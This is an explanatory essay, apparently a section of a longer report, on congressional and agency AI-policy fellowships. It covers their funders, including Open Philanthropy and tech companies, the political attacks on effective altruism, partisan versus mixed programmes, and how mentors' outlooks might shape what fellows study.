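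The most serious drawback of discretion is that it can discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. A fellow who has learned never to embarrass the boss may also keep quiet about misconduct, especially if they need a reference. Discretion also protects bad supervisors. The TechCongress fellows who wanted blunter warnings about certain offices had presumably not heard enough before choosing an office.

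Defenders can point out that the written rules make exceptions for whistleblowers. The nondisclosure agreement for classified information preserves people's rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. According to ODNI's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a 2012 law required agencies to update their nondisclosure agreements to match the law's whistleblower protections. The State Department exempts legally protected disclosures from its review. The House code forbids members and employees to retaliate against "any individual" who gives truthful information to the ethics committee, law enforcement or some other bodies. That wording should protect a fellow whose salary comes from outside the House, even though the code doesn't count that fellow as an employee.

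These protections depend on who receives the information, so someone who gives classified evidence to a journalist can't rely on them. It is also very hard to prove that a lukewarm reference was retaliation. Mentors who teach fellows to keep confidences should therefore also explain where to report wrongdoing, and name at least one person to talk to who has no say over the fellow's reference.

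## Press investigations and funding records: the politics of mentor networks

Journalists and watchdog groups have tried to identify who influences fellows by finding out who pays them and which offices they work in. Funding records and staff lists are good evidence of these connections but much weaker evidence of influence, because there is no public record of what mentors tell fellows in private.

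### Open Philanthropy's money in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that incubated Horizon, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, explained in its account of the report that the money reached the fellows through Horizon.

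Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, lists many of the offices where fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. His three closest allies on the subject, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees that help write AI rules.

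Critics in Politico's reporting said the fellows had a conflict of interest because they were working on policies that their funder cared about. They also said the network would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks, such as losing control of advanced AI, and away from rules that would address present harms and restrict technology companies now.

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* returned to the subject and included Horizon's reply. Horizon said it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. It also said its fellows and donors come from across the political spectrum.

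The reply is convincing about who gives the orders, since a legislative director has no reason to let a foundation run the office, but it is less convincing about the fellows' outlook. A programme can select purely on talent and still attract mostly people from the same circles, and Horizon trains its fellows for ten weeks before any host supervises them. A conflict of interest can also exist without anyone giving instructions. Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog group that examined the Senate's disclosure files, told the Examiner that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

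The Examiner's most specific example concerns computer chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support export controls on chips, so the bill is consistent with a funder influencing policy through a fellow. But the Examiner couldn't establish what the fellow did, because Banks's office didn't respond. Banks may have wanted a fellow who understood chips because he was already worried about China.

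Stretton described the fellows as people the AI industry had inserted into Congress. The chip example doesn't fit that description very well, because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and a foundation worried about AI can want policies that a company selling it opposes.

News outlets also turned the same findings into different stories. Lazzaro presented the fellowships as Silicon Valley trying to sway the government from the inside, while the Daily Caller News Foundation described a left-wing billionaire's network. Both relied on Politico, so neither independently confirms its findings. Lazzaro also called the influence covert, which is only partly fair, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, two of which mention work on export controls.

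Some people in the effective altruism movement thought Politico had made ordinary philanthropy look sinister. One commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on an effective altruism forum, accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage but still saw a real problem to discuss. The commenter cited a claim by the activist Holly Elmore that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development for fear of losing influence with AI companies. If Elmore is right, funders can narrow the debate through their choice of what to fund, even if they don't tell fellows what to write.

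### Companies that pay for fellows

Politico also reported on a group of AI fellows whom AAAS had sent to Congress with partial funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, AAAS said the five companies supplied about 35% of the programme's operating funds, and scientific foundations, non-profits and individual donors gave the rest. Politico noted that the federal government or scientific foundations pay for most of AAAS's other technology programmes.

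The companies have a more obvious interest in AI legislation than a foundation does, since they would have to obey it. But five rivals pool their money, so each has less influence than a sole sponsor would. Their 35% share of the funding is also well short of the majority that would trigger the Senate's strictest limits on a fellow's work. A fellow might still hesitate before criticising a company that helps pay their salary, and a supervisor who sees only the AAAS name might not realise why.

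Congressional offices without a fellow rarely get neutral advice instead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that companies' own briefings make up for Congress's lack of technical expertise. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in one year and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a non-profit linked to the technology industry flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin. There they met executives and lobbyists from companies, including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

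A trip lasts a few days, though, while a fellow may work in a congressional office for a year and comment on every draft. People who would overlook a lobbyist's lunch may therefore reasonably worry about who pays a fellow. For the same reason, removing fellows from Congress could increase companies' influence, unless Congress hired its own experts to replace them.

### Effective altruism as a political target

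Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reason to decide how their time and money can do the most good. It grew out of a pledge launched in 2009 by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill to give to effective charities. Many of its members now regard preventing an AI catastrophe as a priority.

The movement's opponents include people with power over AI policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned about AI risk and attributes much of their money to a few donors. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of these donors. A spokesperson for the foundation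 replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

A map of donations can show that many groups depend on the same donors, but not that the groups coordinate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that they were more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested.

The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused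 the movement of trying to strong-arm the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

On the day Gold's article appeared, the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which extended the charge from one foundation to people close to an AI company. Scribner notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, but that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei, who run the company, has identified as an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy has changed its name to Coefficient Giving, so anyone tracing a fellow's funding now has to look for both names.

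Critics on the left make almost the opposite charge. In a New Republic article, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Republican supervisor might therefore suspect a fellow of opposing the AI industry because of who funds them, while a Democratic supervisor might suspect the same fellow of defending it.

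There is little public evidence of how the dispute has affected fellows and mentors. Nobody seems to have documented an agency rejecting a fellow because of a funder's philosophy, although an agency could reject one without giving its reason. A fellow whose programme has received money from Open Philanthropy may find a placement in the Defense Department awkward, and should tell the host about the funding before a colleague finds it online.

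Mentors have a reason to be less open. Ryan Kidd suspected in 2024 that some potential governance mentors were avoiding MATS because of its association with AI alignment, and the attacks can only have made that association more damaging. Others may keep mentoring but leave old jobs and grants off their biographies. That would make mentor networks harder to trace, when the investigators wanted the opposite.

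### Programmes for conservatives and for both parties

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, trains conservatives who already work in policy. Its summer 2026 programme had 20 places and ran for eight weeks, according to FAI's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. Fellows kept their jobs, attended weekly lunches or dinners and a weekend retreat, and wrote a two-page policy memo or did an equivalent project. An experienced practitioner gave each fellow one-to-one career advice, and an assigned mentor helped with the memo.

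The next cohort will join the same Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) programme under a new name, the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*. The change probably follows President Trump's September 2026 order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order doesn't bind think tanks, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. FAI has also changed the job title of its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, from director of artificial intelligence to director of super intelligence.

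The six listed subjects haven't changed apart from the wording. The fellowship still recruits conservatives, although its name no longer includes the word "conservative". FAI now expects two to three hours a week, or 16 to 24 hours over the programme, plus the retreat. The new call still offers a mentor for the memo but no longer mentions one-to-one career guidance. If FAI has dropped that guidance, fellows will lose the part of the mentoring that matters most to someone changing jobs.

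FAI also works with organisations that its political allies might distrust. In August 2026, about three weeks before the Defense Department's post, FAI and Horizon ran a three-day workshop together in Washington. According to the notice at Harvard, 42 people attended the previous year's workshop, and nearly 90% said it made them more excited about a career in policy. Some of them now work at or with the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or conservative think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation. Participants also meet administration officials, so people from several political camps were still willing to teach newcomers together.

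Hammond also mentors at MATS. The stream described in MATS's *FAI AI Team* offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week. Its suggested projects include writing model legislation for testing AI under relaxed rules, studying independent auditors, and developing conservative and centre-right AI talent and placing it quickly. A fellow who chose the talent project would build a network instead of writing about a policy. This might be good training in how offices hire, but it would give the fellow little practice in judging whether a measure works.

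TechCongress has placed fellows with both parties for years, including in the offices that Shorr studied in 2018. *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a data scientist who joined the Democratic minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. The conflict-of-interest statement that TechCongress fellows sign covers an individual's stake in a bill, but not whether the people who train and advise the fellows share an outlook.

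### How a shared outlook could spread

Mentors can influence which questions fellows study, and they rarely need to forbid one to do it. A mentor who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI will probably have more to say about a plan to monitor advanced models than about one to regulate benefits software. The mentor will also know more people who could help with the monitoring plan. The fellow notices which idea got the longer conversation and chooses that one.

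Small preferences add up when the same outlook affects several decisions. Suppose 100 newcomers want to study how agencies use AI to decide who gets benefits, and another 100 want to study biological attacks that use AI. At three stages (admission, the choice of project and an extension), mentors approve 70% of the first group and 90% of the second:

first group: 100 × 0.7³ ≈ 34

second group: 100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73

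Mentors approved most requests from both groups at every stage, but more than twice as many people end up working on biological attacks. Those 73 are then more likely to become mentors.

But mentors may agree because they are right. As Adelstein told Roytburg, some wealthy people taking a risk seriously isn't an argument against the risk. A newcomer whose mentors all think a question is unimportant should ask them for the best argument that it matters. If none of them can give one, they probably haven't considered the question properly.

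Syllabuses are more direct evidence than donors' names of what newcomers learn to take seriously. FAI's fellowship covers an overview of the technology, national security, energy, competition with China, labour markets, and "Safety & Family", which is about AI's effects on children and families. None of the six topics is specifically about losing control of AI or discrimination by algorithms, although a speaker could raise either. The joint workshop with Horizon covered many of the same subjects and added cybersecurity, the government's use of AI, and free speech. Neither list is dominated by the long-term risks that worried the critics in Politico's coverage.

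FAI's network deserves the same scrutiny. In its fellowship call, FAI lists the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and a senior National Security Council official, apparently as speakers. It describes the fellowship there as fully funded but doesn't name the funders.

### What people have counted

The available figures come from different years and measure different things, so readers can't add them up.

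| What someone counted | Result | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators whom Politico named as hosts of fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Lazzaro | Party of the committee hosts |
| Horizon fellows placed in Congress, by 2025 | 9 with Republicans, 6 with Democrats | Washington Examiner | Fellows' subjects and views |
| FAI fellows from two cohorts who work in members' personal offices | 9 with Republicans, none with Democrats | Foundation for American Innovation | Which party's staff the other 6 in Congress belong to |
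| TechCongress supervisors interviewed in 2018 | 4 for Democrats, 3 for Republicans | Shorr | Party of every host office since 2016 |
| Known gifts to Horizon from Dustin Moskovitz's foundations | $2.9 million at the start, $11.8 million in 2023 | Washington Examiner | Share of Horizon's total income |
| Five companies' share of funding for AAAS's AI fellows | About 35% | Asia Business Daily | Amount from each company |
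| Effective altruists in a 2024 survey who lean left | 70% | Forlini | How many fellows or mentors belong to the movement |

Horizon's placements are split almost evenly between the parties. With 15 fellows, chance alone would often produce a split of nine to six, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. This is decent evidence against the charge that Horizon serves one party, but not against the charge about outlook, because a Republican and a Democratic office can each host a fellow who thinks catastrophic risks matter most.

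FAI lists 38 past fellows from its summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, 15 of whom work in Congress. The fellowship is part-time, so most of them probably had similar jobs already, and the list is better evidence of whom FAI reaches than of how it affects their careers. One FAI fellow works for Todd Young, who also hosted one of the fellows in Politico's report, so at least one office has drawn on both networks.

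The funding figures are also incomplete. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given Horizon millions more, but it distributes money on behalf of many wealthy donors, and the Examiner doesn't identify which of them wanted to support Horizon.

Mentors' past employers might reveal more than political party or funding. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both previously worked at CSET. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows and employs MATS mentors. These links make a shared outlook more likely, but former colleagues often disagree, and somebody close to Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows do too. That source was anonymous and friendly to Horizon, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

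Nobody has published a list of mentors across programmes with their previous jobs and funders, or a count of how many fellows study each policy question. Programmes could also ask fellows to rank ten policy questions by importance when they arrive and again when they leave, and have mentors rank the same questions separately. If fellows moved towards their own mentor's ranking, that could mean they had adopted the mentor's outlook or simply learned some facts.

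Comparing fellows whose mentors disagree would help separate these explanations. The fellows' rankings should become more alike if they are mainly learning facts, and diverge if they are mainly absorbing their mentors' outlooks. Programmes would have to assign some mentors at random, because fellows otherwise choose people they already agree with.

### Separate programmes or mixed ones

The practical case for separate programmes is that nearly all congressional jobs are partisan. A Republican office is more likely to trust a recommendation from a conservative mentor, who also knows which arguments its voters will accept. Conservatives may also speak more freely in a separate programme. If 70% of effective altruists lean left, a programme that recruits heavily through that movement will have few conservatives to learn from, even if it selects fairly.

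Separate programmes also protect the field against political attacks. If the administration refused to work with fellows from one network, another could still supply people who understand AI. Some funders think conservatives need their own effort. In July 2026 the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But that project aims to persuade people, and a fellowship that used mentors for the same purpose would be teaching fellows what to conclude.

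A partisan programme also depends on its party. FAI adopted the president's preferred word for AI within weeks. That is harmless in itself, but it would be more worrying if mentors dropped a research question just as quickly because the White House disliked it. Progressive programmes would have the same problem under a Democratic president.

Programmes with fellows from both parties give newcomers practice in predicting what opponents will say, because some of those opponents are in the same programme. This is useful in AI policy, where bills such as the FRONTIER Act have drawn sponsors from both parties. But if the staff and mentors all think alike about AI, the mix of parties adds less than it seems to.

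The best arrangement is probably to recruit separately and do some of the teaching together. The joint workshop already brings newcomers together before they go on to Horizon's programmes or FAI's, but it lasts only three days. Mentors at each organisation could keep up the contact by reviewing memos by the other's fellows. An FAI memo is only two pages, so a Horizon mentor could read it and write down the strongest objection in half an hour.
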